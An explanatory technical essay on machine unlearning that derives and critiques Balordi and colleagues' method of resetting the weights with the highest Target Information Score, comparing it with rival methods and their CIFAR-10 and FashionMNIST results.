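# Machine unlearning by resetting the most informative weights, and the influence that can remain

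## Machine unlearning and the idea of resetting part of a network

Machine unlearning is the removal of particular training data's influence from a trained machine-learning model. The idea goes back to Cao and Yang. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits them with setting the goal in 2015 that later work has pursued, which is that the updated model's outputs should follow the same distribution as those of a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to ask an organisation to erase their data, and an organisation that has trained a model on those data then has to consider whether erasing the records is enough. Operators may also want to remove examples that were mislabelled or tampered with. In all these cases, the training data consist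 of the forgotten data, whose influence is to be removed, and the retained data, which are the rest.

Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, proposed a way to unlearn data by changing only part of a neural network. They score every adjustable number in the network by how much it reveals about the forgotten data, then reset only the highest-scoring numbers to the random values they had before training. The procedure is simple and takes much less computation than training again. It is harder to tell whether it removes the data's influence or mainly its most visible effects, partly because of how a network stores what it learns.

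### Why deleting the files is not enough

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights, or parameters in many papers. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, multiplied by a weight of 0.8, adds 0.4 to a sum. The network feeds many such sums into further sums until it produces a probability for each of the ten digits. Weights that act at the same stage of the calculation form a layer. A simple layer that turns 100 numbers into 10 has 1,000 weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output.

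The training program starts by setting each weight to a random value, such as 0.013, before the network processes any images. It then computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss on an image is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1.

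To reduce the loss, the program uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose the loss were 2(*w* − 3)², where *w* is the only weight. At *w* = 5, the loss is 8 and the gradient is also 8, which is positive, so lowering *w* slightly lowers the loss. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient from *w* takes *w* to 4.2 and the loss to 2.88. Training repeats such steps thousands of times, each on a small batch of examples.

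Each training step depends on the examples in its batch and on the weights left by earlier steps. One person's photographs therefore affect the network directly when their batch comes up, and indirectly afterwards, because every later step starts from slightly different weights. Deleting the photographs from the disk after training does not change the weights. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that a model retains information from data that an organisation has erased from its databases.

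In a membership inference attack, the attacker looks at a model's output for an example and tries to tell whether the example was in the training data. Networks often give higher probabilities to their answers on examples they were trained on, so a crude version of the attack guesses "yes" whenever that probability is above, say, 0.95. If half the examples are from the training data, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Balordi and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack was right 64.4% of the time before any unlearning, and 49.8% of the time on a network trained without the data in question.

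A backdoor leaves a cruder trace. Someone plants a trigger in the training data so that the network gives a chosen wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. In the same paper's example, one participant added a white 3×3-pixel patch to the corner of its digit images and labeled them all "9". The network then classified almost every test image with the patch as a 9, whatever the digit, and deleting the patched training images afterwards would not have changed that.

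### The retrained model as the standard

Showing that such traces are gone requires a comparison with a model that never had them. This is usually a model retrained from scratch on only the retained data. No step of its training uses the forgotten data, so it cannot contain their influence.

Influence is narrower than knowledge, though. A model retrained without the forgotten examples may still classify some of them correctly, because the retained data taught it the same patterns. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the target as only the additional knowledge the model gained from training on the forgotten examples. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much can legitimately remain. In one of its experiments, ten participants held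 different mixes of photographs from 100 classes, and the researchers retrained the network without one participant's data. The retrained network still labelled 61.3% of that participant's images correctly, compared with 63.9% of ordinary test images. Among the 5% of the participant's images whose correct classification depended most on being in the training data, it labelled 21.7% correctly. A method that reduced accuracy on all the forgotten images to zero would have removed much more than their influence.

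A wrong answer does not prove that a model has unlearned the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematical problems. If its owner makes it fail on those problems, it can appear to have forgotten them while keeping the general skill it learned from them. Under the retraining standard, the model may keep that skill only if it would have learned it from the retained data anyway.

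The standard is expensive to meet because each deletion request would require repeating the whole training run. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that some current models have trillions of weights and that owners of deployed models often no longer have full access to the original training data, without which faithful retraining is impossible.

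The same authors think the field should stop using the retrained model as its target. They note that generative models have reproduced copyrighted material that was never in their training data, so even a perfect match to a retrained model does not ensure acceptable output. Small differences in the weights can also cause large differences in behaviour. They would prefer a model trained on someone's data, with a statistical guarantee against revealing private information, to one that was never trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. That preference is sensible for someone worried about disclosure, but the comparison with retraining is hard to replace when the question is whether a dataset still affects a model.

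### Exact and approximate unlearning

Retraining a network twice produces two different networks, because the initial weights and the order of the batches differ from run to run. Definitions of unlearning therefore compare probability distributions over models rather than single models.

Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to follow the same distribution as a model retrained without the deleted data. Retraining satisfies this trivially. SISA, another exact method, takes less computation. It splits the training data into separate portions and trains a sub-model on each, so the operator only has to retrain the sub-model that used the deleted example. The operator has to plan for this before training begins. Yoon and colleagues consider exact unlearning rarely attainable for large models.

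Approximate unlearning starts from the network that already exists, modifies it, and accepts some distance from the retrained model. One widely used way to bound the distance comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one record. For every set *S* of possible models it demands

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

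and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of outcomes can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, call approximate unlearning strong if the two models' weights have similar distributions and weak if only their final outputs do. Weak unlearning is easier to achieve, but it guarantees nothing about the network's internals. Resetting part of a network is an approximate method. Balordi and colleagues use information theory to choose which weights to reset, but they prove no bound like the one above, and their evidence for the method comes from experiments that measure outputs.

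### Why the method arose in federated learning

The resetting method was designed for federated learning, in which several parties, called clients, train a shared model without sharing their data. Five hospitals might do this with their patients' scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own scans and sends the resulting changes in the weights to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends the new network back for another round. If one hospital withdraws and asks the others to forget its contribution, the server cannot filter out that hospital's scans because it never had them. Retraining would require the remaining hospitals to take part in every round again, and some of them may have left in the meantime. With the resetting method, each client makes one pass over its own data after training and sends the server summary figures for each weight, which the server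 uses to decide which weights to reset. The calculation does not require several clients, so it applies equally to a network trained on one machine.

### The case for resetting, and two doubts

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the term "localised unlearning" for any method that changes only a selected subset of the weights. Its selection rule uses curvature, the second derivative of the loss, which measures how quickly the loss's slope changes as a weight changes.

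In the earlier example, 2(*w* − 3)², the curvature is 4, and moving *w* by 1 from its best value of 3 raises the loss by 2. If the loss were 0.02(*w* − 3)², the curvature would be 0.04 and the same move would raise the loss by 0.02. High curvature therefore means that the loss on the given data depends strongly on the weight's exact value.

With more than one weight, the second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian matrix, with an entry for every pair of weights. For a loss of 2*a*² + 3*ab* + 5*b*², the entry for *a* with itself is 4, the entry for *b* with itself is 10, and the entry for the pair is 3. The diagonal contains the 4 and the 10, which are each weight's own curvature. A network of ten million weights has a Hessian of a hundred trillion entries but a diagonal of only ten million, so Balordi and colleagues use the diagonal and ignore the interactions between weights.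 They score each weight by comparing its curvature on the forgotten data with its curvature on all the training data.

The method then returns the chosen weights to their initial values, which a random number generator drew before training began. A reset weight's value therefore holds nothing learned from the forgotten data or any other training data. The operator doesn't have to work out how the forgotten data changed the weight, which would be nearly impossible because their effects carry through every later training step. The operator needs only the initial values, or the generator's seed to draw them again. A reset weight still depends on the forgotten data only because those data helped determine which weights to reset.

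Zero and a fresh random draw are also clean values, since neither contains any trace of the data. Wei and colleagues, who reset weights in a rival method, decided against zeros and drew new values by the same rule that had produced the original ones. Resetting a weight to any clean value also erases what it had learned from the retained data.

The appeal of the method therefore depends on the forgotten data having left nearly all its traces in a small share of the weights. Resetting those weights would then remove the traces with little effect on the network's other abilities. It is not clear that networks store traces this way. Wei and colleagues warn that the weights most important to the forgotten data may hold knowledge shared with the retained data as well as details specific to the forgotten examples. They instead reset the weights that mattered least to the retained data, and they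 came close to the retrained model by resetting 40% of the network and then training it further on the retained data. That is not a small share, although a different rule for choosing weights might require resetting fewer.

Such a rule is difficult to check directly because nobody has an independent record of which weights hold a given piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a testbed for this problem in language models, cites earlier studies in which the success of unlearning or editing did not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods picked.

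Even if the rule finds the right weights to reset, the others may still carry influence from the forgotten data. Batches containing that data changed them too, and they adjusted to other weights that the data had changed. A weight that ended at 0.41, but would have ended at 0.39 without the forgotten data, stays at 0.41 if its score is too low for a reset. One such difference is negligible, but the method leaves most weights as they were. Balordi and colleagues typically reset between 4% and 7% of the weights in their experiments, so more than 90% kept whatever the forgotten data had contributed to them.

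## How the score for each weight is derived

Balordi and colleagues derive their score from the privacy question of how precisely someone who can see the trained weights could work out whether training used the forgotten data. They split the answer into one contribution per weight, and the Target Information Score (TIS) ranks the weights by that contribution.

### The attacker and her estimate

The attacker wants to know a number *t*, which is 1 if training used the forgotten data and 0 if it did not. Only those two values occur in practice, but the derivation needs *t* to vary smoothly. Balordi and colleagues therefore let it multiply the forgotten data's part of the loss. If the forgotten data make up a share *p* of all the training data, the loss becomes

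*L*ₜ = (1 − *p*) · (loss on retained data) + *t* · *p* · (loss on forgotten data).

At *t* = 0.5, each forgotten example counts half as much as a retained one.

This attacker is stronger than the one in the paper's experiments, who sees only the network's outputs. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) studies networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of taking small steps on random batches. It shows that the best possible membership test on such a network requires access to the weights. Starting the derivation from the weights is therefore more cautious.

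Even with the weights in hand, the attacker cannot read off *t* exactly, because training is partly random. Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the weights she sees depends on *t*. If ρₜ(θ) is the probability density of training ending at the weights θ, then

*I*(*t*) = average of (d log ρₜ(θ) / d*t*)²,

where the average runs over all the weights that training could have produced. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, the variance of any unbiased estimate of *t* is at least 1/*I*(*t*). With an information of 100, the attacker's standard error is at least 0.1, which may be small enough to tell 0 from 1. With an information of 0.01 it is at least 10, and her estimate is useless.

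Balordi and colleagues evaluate the information at *t* = 1 because the network they want to change used the forgotten data. The result is a local measure of how well the attacker could distinguish full use of that data from slightly less than full use, whereas a real attacker has to distinguish full use from none.

### From the loss to a formula

Calculating the information requires a formula for ρₜ. Balordi and colleagues model the trained weights as a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the trained solution with covariance *C*²*H*ₜ⁻¹, where *H*ₜ is the Hessian of *L*ₜ and the constant *C* sets the overall spread. The Hessian is inverted because the idea is that the more steeply the loss curves around a weight's trained value, the more precisely training determines that weight.

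Keeping only the Hessian's diagonal gives each weight its own independent bell curve with variance σ² = *C*²/*h*, where *h* is the weight's curvature on all the training data. With *C* = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.005 for a weight with a curvature of 4 and 0.05 for one with a curvature of 0.04.

Independence also turns the total information into a sum with one term per weight. As *t* falls from 1, the forgotten data contribute less curvature and the bell curve widens. Let *z* be the weight's distance from the centre, counted in standard deviations, and let σ′ be the rate at which σ changes with *t*. The derivative of the log density is then (*z*² − 1) · σ′/σ. For a bell curve, the average of (*z*² − 1)² is 2. Since σ = *C*/√*h*, the ratio σ′/σ equals −*h*′/(2*h*), and the weight's term in the sum comes to

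½ (*h*′/*h*)².

The constant *C* cancels, so the factor of 1/*C*⁴ in front of the sum in the last line of the paper's appendix is a mistake. It does not affect the ranking, because the factor is the same for every weight.

The rate *h*′ is easy to find, because *t* multiplies only the forgotten data's part of the loss. If *f* is the weight's curvature on the forgotten data, *h*′ = *p* · *f*. The share *p* and the factor ½ are also the same for every weight, so leaving them out does not change the order. What remains is the score:

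TIS = (*f*/*h*)².

Resetting a weight makes its value independent of *t*, so its term in the sum drops to zero. If the model is right, resetting the highest-scoring weights removes more information than resetting any other set of the same size.

### An example with five clients

Suppose five clients hold equal amounts of data and one leaves. Then *p* = 0.2, and a weight's curvature on all the data is 0.2 times its curvature on the forgotten data plus 0.8 times its curvature on the retained data. Four weights might score as follows.

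| Curvature on forgotten data | Curvature on retained data | Curvature on all data | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 50 | 48 | 0.69 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0.0008 | 25 |

The method is designed to find weights like the one with curvatures 4 and 0, whose value matters only to the departing client's data. The weight with curvatures 40 and 50 matters ten times as much to that client's data, but it matters even more to the other clients' data. Its low score prevents a reset that would damage the network for everyone. As long as the retained data's curvature is not negative, no score can exceed 1/*p*², which is 25 here. If the departing data were 1% of the total, the maximum would be 10,000.

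Moving the weight in the last row by 1 would raise the loss on the forgotten data by about 0.002, while the same move in the weight with curvatures 40 and 50 would raise it by about 20. Yet the weight in the last row ties for first place, because multiplying both of a weight's curvatures by the same number leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore does not indicate how heavily the forgotten data depend on a weight.

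*A Principled Framework for Parameter Estimation in Federated Unlearning* (Balordi, 2025) interprets high curvature as a sign that a weight is "highly sensitive and critical to minimizing loss for that specific data", and describes the top-scoring weights as the ones most responsible for memorising the forgotten data. This explanation fits *f* alone, but the score divides *f* by *h*. A high score therefore means only that the forgotten data supply an unusually large share of the weight's curvature, and that curvature may be tiny.

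A ratio is still useful because it is unaffected by rescaling weights in ways that leave the network's outputs unchanged. In many networks, you can multiply all the weights leading into a unit by ten and divide all the weights leading out of it by ten without changing any output. The curvature of each incoming weight then falls a hundredfold on every dataset, so a score based on *f* alone would rank those weights lower. The TIS would stay the same because the factor of a hundred cancels in the ratio.

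The ratio is undefined when a weight has no curvature on any of the data, because the formula gives 0/0. Balordi and colleagues leave such weights out of the calculation and list this as one of their framework's limitations. Nearly identical weights can therefore be treated differently, since a weight with curvatures 0.000004 and 0 scores 25, while a weight with curvatures 0 and 0 has no score. In a large network, rounding error could decide whether a weight with almost no curvature gets a score.

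The score also depends on how the loss is averaged. The paper's formula divides *L*ₜ by the full number of training examples even when *t* is 0, whereas someone who retrained without the forgotten data would average over only the retained examples. The two averages have the same minimum but different curvatures. Redoing the derivation with an average over the examples actually in use changes the score to (*f*/*h* − 1)². The score for the weight with curvatures 1 and 1 then drops from 1 to 0, which seems right because its curvature would be the same with or without the departing client. The score for a weight with curvatures 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the loss on the forgotten data, rises from 0 to 1. The paper's version suits a model in which more data narrow the scatter of the trained weights, but a training program that averages the loss over batches doesn't have that effect built in.

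### Does training behave as the model assumes?

The Gaussian model assumes that training reaches a minimum of the loss. Balordi and colleagues trained their larger network, a ResNet18, for 40 passes through the data and their smaller one for six. Their logarithmic loss would be zero only if the network gave the right answer a probability of exactly 1, which no network with finite weights can do. If a network can classify every training example correctly, making its weights larger will usually lower the loss a little further, so there may be no minimum. The slope of the loss where training stops can still be small enough for the approximation to be useful.

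The shape of the Gaussian is more doubtful. A covariance proportional to the inverse Hessian is what one gets near a minimum if the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially with their loss. Suri and colleagues examined that exponential rule, which an earlier theory of membership inference had used, and concluded that it oversimplifies stochastic gradient descent. They work instead from a formula for how batch noise scatters the weights around a minimum. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the variance in a direction with curvature *h* is proportional to

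1 / (2 − λ*h*/(1 + μ)),

where λ is the step size and μ is the momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. Balordi and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9. With those settings, a direction with a curvature of 4 has about 1% more variance than a direction with a curvature of 0.004. Under the inverse-Hessian model it would have a thousand times less.

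If batch noise were the attacker's main source of uncertainty, a weight's spread would hardly depend on its curvature, and the quantity that the TIS measures would contain almost no information about *t*. The comparison is not decisive, because the formula describes a single training process that has settled near one minimum with some loss remaining, whereas federated training averages several clients' changes, and different initial values can lead to quite different solutions. It still means that the inverse-Hessian covariance needs its own justification for networks trained this way.

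Keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian treats the weights as independent, which they are not. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) reports an error of 4.9 for the diagonal approximation, when the largest curvature in any direction was about 5. Those measurements come from random points around the initial weights, so the error at a trained solution could be quite different. In some directions, the measured curvature was as low as −0.8. A Gaussian cannot have a negative variance, and Balordi and colleagues assume that every diagonal entry they use is positive. They can instead compute the diagonal of the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian whose diagonal entries are never negative.

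### The shift that the score leaves out

Balordi and colleagues also keep the centre of the Gaussian fixed, assuming that for values of *t* close to 1, the minimum of the loss stays where it is and only the spread around it changes. But the minimum does move, because it is the point where the forgotten and retained data pull each weight equally in opposite directions. Reducing *t* weakens the forgotten data's pull, which shifts the minimum towards values that fit the retained data better.

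Restricting *t* to a narrow range does not solve the problem, because Fisher information depends on rates of change at *t* = 1, and the centre moves at the same rate there however narrow the range. Over a range half as wide, the centre moves about half as far, but the spread also changes by half as much.

The standard formula for the Fisher information of a Gaussian includes both effects. Engineers call it the Slepian–Bangs formula, and *Cramer-Rao Bounds for Laplacian Matrix Estimation* (2025) gives it for the general case in which the mean and the covariance both depend on the unknown quantity. For one weight it reads

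(rate of change of the mean)² / σ² + 2 (σ′/σ)².

The second part is the one derived above, which leads to the TIS. The first part is missing from the paper, but the paper's own formulas are enough to calculate it. Let *g* be the gradient of the forgotten data's loss with respect to the weight. Setting the slope of *L*ₜ to zero and differentiating with respect to *t* shows that the minimum moves at a rate of −*p* · *g*/*h*. Dividing the square of that rate by σ² = *C*²/*h* gives *p*²*g*²/(*C*²*h*). The weight's full contribution is therefore

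*p*² [ *g*² / (*C*²*h*) + ½ (*f*/*h*)² ].

This is a calculation from the paper's model, with the same diagonal Hessian, and not a published finding.

Of the two terms, only the one for the shift depends on the constant *C*, which is the scale of the attacker's uncertainty. Halving *C* quadruples that term and leaves the other unchanged. If an attacker can closely predict where training would have ended, the shift provides nearly all the information, unless *g* is zero.

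If *C* = 0.01, the weight in the example with curvatures 0.004 and 0 has a gradient of 0.0001 on the forgotten data, and the weight with curvatures 40 and 50 has a gradient of 0.3. Leaving aside the common factor *p*², the first weight contributes about 0.1 through the shift and 12.5 through the change in spread, while the second contributes about 18.8 and 0.3. The TIS ranks the first weight, which is nearly irrelevant, far ahead of the second (25 against 0.69), but the full formula ranks the second higher (about 19.1 against 12.6). Removing the forgotten data would move the second weight by roughly 0.00125, nearly as much as its standard deviation of 0.00144.

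Other researchers have simplified the same kind of problem in the opposite way. *Prior-Based Multi-Voltage Threshold Sampling as a Structured Inverse Problem* (2026), which concerns the timing of pulses in radiation detectors, drops the term for the change in spread and keeps the term for the shift, on the grounds that the shift term grows as 1/ε² when the noise shrinks in proportion to ε, while the other term stays constant. Suri and colleagues likewise hold the Hessian fixed and let the minimum move. Their membership score relies heavily on the inverse Hessian multiplied by an example's gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the shift. In simple settings, their attack outperformed the best earlier ones.

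Their choice is easier to defend for their problem, because they ask about one record in a large dataset, and removing one ordinary record hardly changes the curvature. When a client leaves with a fifth of the data, including every example of some class, the curvature could change a great deal, so Balordi and colleagues have a reason to keep the curvature term. They have no comparable reason to drop the term for the shift in the minimum, since removing a fifth of the data should also move the minimum further than removing a single record does.

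Some unlearning methods are based on the shift. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) defines a "self-influence score" for each example as its gradient times the inverse Hessian times its gradient again. With a diagonal Hessian, the score is the sum of *g*²/*h* over the weights, which has the same form as the missing term. In the Hessian-based method examined in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the operator uses the forgotten data's gradient and the Hessian to calculate a step for the weights that is meant to undo the shift, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight. The noise makes any remaining shift harder to detect, much as a larger *C* would.

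### When the gradients are close to zero

The omission is defensible if the network fits its training data almost perfectly. The gradients are then near zero on every example, including the forgotten ones, so removing those examples should hardly move the minimum of the loss.

In a network with a single weight *w*, let the probability of the right answer be 1/(1 + *e*⁻ʷ), and suppose that the curvature is the same on the forgotten and retained data. When the probability is 0.99, *g* is −0.01 and *h* is 0.0099, so *g*²/*h* is about 0.01. When the probability is 0.9999, *g*²/*h* falls to about 0.0001. The ratio *f*/*h* is 1 in both cases. The better fit therefore makes the numerator of the shift term a hundred times smaller without changing the TIS, which is consistent with the defence.

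But *C* may not stay the same as the fit improves. In the Gaussian model, random scatter in a weight raises the loss by *C*²/2 on average. The loss in this example is about 0.01 at the first level of fit and 0.0001 at the second, and a scatter that typically raised the loss by 0.005 would be incompatible with a loss of 0.0001. If *C*² falls in proportion to the loss, the two effects cancel; if *C*² equals the loss, for instance, the shift term is about 1 and the other term is ½ at both levels. Small gradients therefore justify leaving out the shift only if the attacker's uncertainty stays large in comparison. The paper does not estimate *C*.

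The paper's accuracy figures support the defence better in one experiment than in another. When Balordi and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images among clients in unequal mixtures of classes, the original network classified 99.94% of the forgotten images correctly, so most of their gradients were probably small. Accuracy is only a rough guide to gradient size, because a network can give the correct class a probability of 0.6 and still have a sizeable gradient. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, each client had a class that no other client held, and the original network's accuracy on the departing client's class was 69.47%. If that figure is for training images, the network got about three in ten of them wrong, and the gradients for those images cannot have been close to zero. The average gradient could be small only if the individual gradients largely cancelled out.

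Measuring the gradients would be more informative than inferring them from accuracy, and it would take little extra work, because the backward pass that clients already run to obtain the curvatures also yields the gradients. Estimating *C* would be harder, since it would mean training the network several times and measuring how much the weights vary between runs.

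## The reset procedure and the choice of removal percentage

Once every weight has a score, the operator decides how much of each layer to reset. Balordi and colleagues control this with a setting called the removal percentage, but they gave it different meanings in the August and October 2025 versions of their paper. They also moved a retraining step out of the main procedure in the later version, so the two versions' figures are hard to compare. They withdrew the paper in January 2026 in favour of a substantially revised manuscript.

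### From a deletion request to a reset network

A deletion request can cover a whole client, a class of images or any other part of the training data. Each client divides its examples into those to forget and those to keep. It then computes the Hessian diagonal of the loss on each group and sends both diagonals to the server, along with each group's size.

The server averages the lists, weighting each in proportion to its number of examples. Suppose two hospitals report the following curvatures for a single network weight.

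| | Examples to forget | Their curvature | Examples to keep | Their curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 6 | 150 | 2 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 2 | 250 | 1 |

The average curvature is 4 on the forgotten data and 1.9 on all 500 examples, so the score is (4/1.9)², or about 4.4. The server computes this score for every weight, sorts the weights within each layer by score, and resets the highest-scoring ones to their initial values. The sorting and resetting take almost no time.

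Ranking weights within each layer spreads the resets through the network. A single ranking of all the weights could reset one entire layer and leave another untouched. But ranking within layers also resets some weights in every layer, even one where the forgotten data left no distinctive trace. If every weight in a layer scored 1, because its curvature was the same on the forgotten data as on the data as a whole, a removal percentage of 30% would still reset 30% of them.

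Balordi and colleagues suggest computing the curvatures as soon as training ends, so that the server can respond quickly to a deletion request. This works well when a whole client leaves, because all of its data must be forgotten. It works less well for scattered examples, because nobody knows in advance which ones people will ask to delete. A client could store the diagonal for its full dataset, compute the diagonal for only the forgotten data when a request arrives, and subtract to get the diagonal for the remaining data. But the stored values are valid only for the weights at which the client computed them, so clients would have to recompute them after each deletion.

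A departing client has to cooperate unless it has already sent its figures. Wei and colleagues' rival method ranks weights using only the remaining clients' gradients, so it can be used even after a client has left or deleted its data.

The two lists are also large. For a ResNet18, which has about 11 million weights, they contain about 22 million numbers, twice as many as a client sends in an ordinary training round. However, the server doesn't have to store past updates, as it does in some other federated methods. Balordi calls the lists a "privacy-safe" summary of the client's data, but he doesn't measure what a server could learn from them. If the request is to forget a single image, the list for the forgotten data describes only that image.

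Some substitutes for the Hessian diagonal take less computation. *PrivacyCD* (2025), a method for removing students' records from models that estimate what the students have learned, uses the diagonal of a Fisher information matrix, which requires only ordinary gradients and approximates the Hessian near a minimum of the loss. Balordi and colleagues offer a random approximation to the Gauss–Newton diagonal, which is faster but slightly less precise. Precision matters because the method resets the highest-ranked weights, and errors tend to collect at the top of the ranking. *PrivacyCD* notes that training noise can give a single weight a spuriously high importance, and it adjusts each weight's score using information from higher levels of the network. The TIS has no such adjustment, although it is very sensitive to errors in weights with almost no curvature.

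### Retraining only the reset weights

Resetting weights usually lowers accuracy on the retained data as well. Balordi's doctoral paper therefore includes a third step, in which the clients train for one more epoch (one pass through the data), using only their retained data and changing only the reset weights. The October version presents this step as optional in an appendix and leaves it out of the main results.

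TRIM, the software that does this, keeps a frozen copy of every layer with zeros in the positions of the reset weights. It stores the trainable values for those positions in a separate, much shorter list. Each time the network processes a batch, TRIM adds these values into the gaps and runs the network as usual. In a layer of ten weights with one reset, the training program can change only that weight, and the other nine keep their values from the original training.

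In the main text and Balordi's doctoral paper, the reset weights return to their initial values, but the TRIM pseudocode gives "zeros or original values" as the suggested starting point for the trainable values. Zeros would also remove the trained values. "Original values", however, could mean the trained values themselves, because the pseudocode describes its input as the parameters of the original, trained model and copies the frozen weights from there. Starting from those values would undo the reset before retraining began, and the step would amount to fine-tuning the highest-scoring weights. The more natural reading is "initial values", but anyone reimplementing the method from the pseudocode could get this wrong.

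This focused retraining probably saves little computation compared with an ordinary epoch, although Balordi presents it as far more efficient. The reset weights are scattered through every layer, so the training program still has to run each batch forwards through the whole network and send gradients back through it. The method should save most on communication, because a client that trains 5% of the weights only has to send updates for that 5%.

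Even one epoch has a large effect on networks of this size. Balordi and colleagues found that it removed much of their method's advantage over resetting the same number of randomly chosen weights in each layer.

### Two meanings of removal percentage

In the August version, the removal percentage is a share of each layer's weights. At 40%, the server resets the highest-scoring 40% of the weights in every layer. In the October version, the percentage is a share of each layer's total TIS. At 40%, the server adds up the scores in the layer, then resets weights from the highest score down until the reset weights account for 40% of that total.

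For example, a layer might have ten weights with scores of 25, 9, 4, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 41. At 40%, the August rule resets the four highest-scoring weights, which have a combined score of 39, or 95% of the total. The October rule resets only the first weight, because its score of 25 already exceeds 16.4, which is 40% of the total.

| Setting | Weights reset, August rule | Share of score removed | Weights reset, October rule | Share of score removed |
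|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 40% | 4 | 95% | 1 | 61% |
| 70% | 7 | 99% | 2 | 83% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.9% | 3 | 93% |

The highest-scoring tenth of a layer's weights always has at least a tenth of the layer's total score. So, apart from rounding, the October rule never resets more weights than the August rule at the same setting, and it usually resets far fewer.

The October rule resets few weights in a layer where a handful have most of the total score, and many in a layer where the scores are nearly equal. This is sensible if the score measures information about the forgotten data, because the percentage then sets how much information to remove rather than how many weights to reset. But a few spurious scores can distort which weights are reset. Suppose the weight that scored 25 has almost no curvature on any data, so that resetting it barely changes the network. At 40%,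 the October rule would reset only that weight, while the August rule would also reset the weights that scored 9, 4 and 1.

### What happens as the setting rises

For the October rule, Balordi and colleagues measured how many weights they had to reset to remove a given share of the score from a network trained on CIFAR-10. To remove the first 50% of the score, they had to reset about 11% of the weights. Going from 50% to 90% required resetting about another 28%. The remaining weights, about 61% of the total, held the last 10% of the score.

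Balordi and colleagues conclude that information about the forgotten data is highly concentrated in a small part of the network. The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because sorting any set of unequal scores in descending order produces a curve of this general shape, with later weights adding less to the total. Squaring the ratio exaggerates the effect. If the forgotten data's curvature is three times the overall curvature for a tenth of the weights and equal to it for the rest, that tenth accounts for 25% of the sum of the ratios but 50% of the sum of their squares. A modest difference in curvature could therefore produce a result close to the one they found.

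A more direct test is what happens to the network's behaviour. Balordi and colleagues varied the setting in the CIFAR-10 experiment where each client had an exclusive class. They tracked two figures, both of which depend on a retrained model. Relative accuracy is the unlearned model's test accuracy divided by the retrained model's. The forgetting score is

(original accuracy − unlearned accuracy) / (original accuracy − retrained accuracy),

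with all three accuracies measured on the forgotten data. It is 0 if unlearning changed nothing and 1 if the unlearned model is exactly as accurate on those data as the retrained one.

At a setting of 30%, the forgetting score had risen by about 0.8, while relative accuracy had fallen by about 0.2. The original model classified 69.5% of the departing client's class correctly and the retrained model none of it, so a forgetting score of 0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of about 14%. Some of the fall in relative accuracy was desirable, because a retrained model cannot recognise a class it has never seen. The retrained model's test accuracy was 73.2%, against 79.7% for the original, so the original's relative accuracy was about 1.09, and a fall of 0.09 would only have brought it level with the retrained model. The remaining 0.11 or so was damage to the rest of what the network had learned.

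Wei and colleagues ran a similar sweep with their method, including its further training on the retained data. They tested the 5% of the departing client's CIFAR-10 images whose correct labelling depended most on their being in the training data. A retrained model labelled 15.9% of these correctly.

| Share of weights reset | Accuracy on the most memorised 5% | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (further training only) | 86.6% | 77.4% |
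| 20% | 43.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 25.6% | 75.4% |
| 60% | 18.2% | 73.5% |
| Retrained model | 15.9% | 74.9% |

Test accuracy falls much more slowly in the sweep by Wei and colleagues than in the one by Balordi and colleagues, even though Wei and colleagues reset far more of the network. Further training, 30 rounds on CIFAR-10, repairs most of the damage. The two sweeps therefore don't show whether it is better to reset 5% or 40%. A method that stops after the reset must leave most of the network unchanged to keep it usable, whether or not the forgotten data also influenced the weights it leaves.

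### Choosing a setting without a retrained model

Balordi and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They divided the images among the clients in three ways. The settings they chose varied widely.

| Dataset | Division among clients | Average setting | Standard deviation (points) | Weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
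| CIFAR-10 | One exclusive class each | 29.5% | 13.9 | 4.3% |
| FashionMNIST | One exclusive class each | 54.0% | 21.0 | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven mixtures | 43.8% | 19.4 | 5.1% |
| FashionMNIST | Uneven mixtures | 25.3% | 13.5 | 4.6% |
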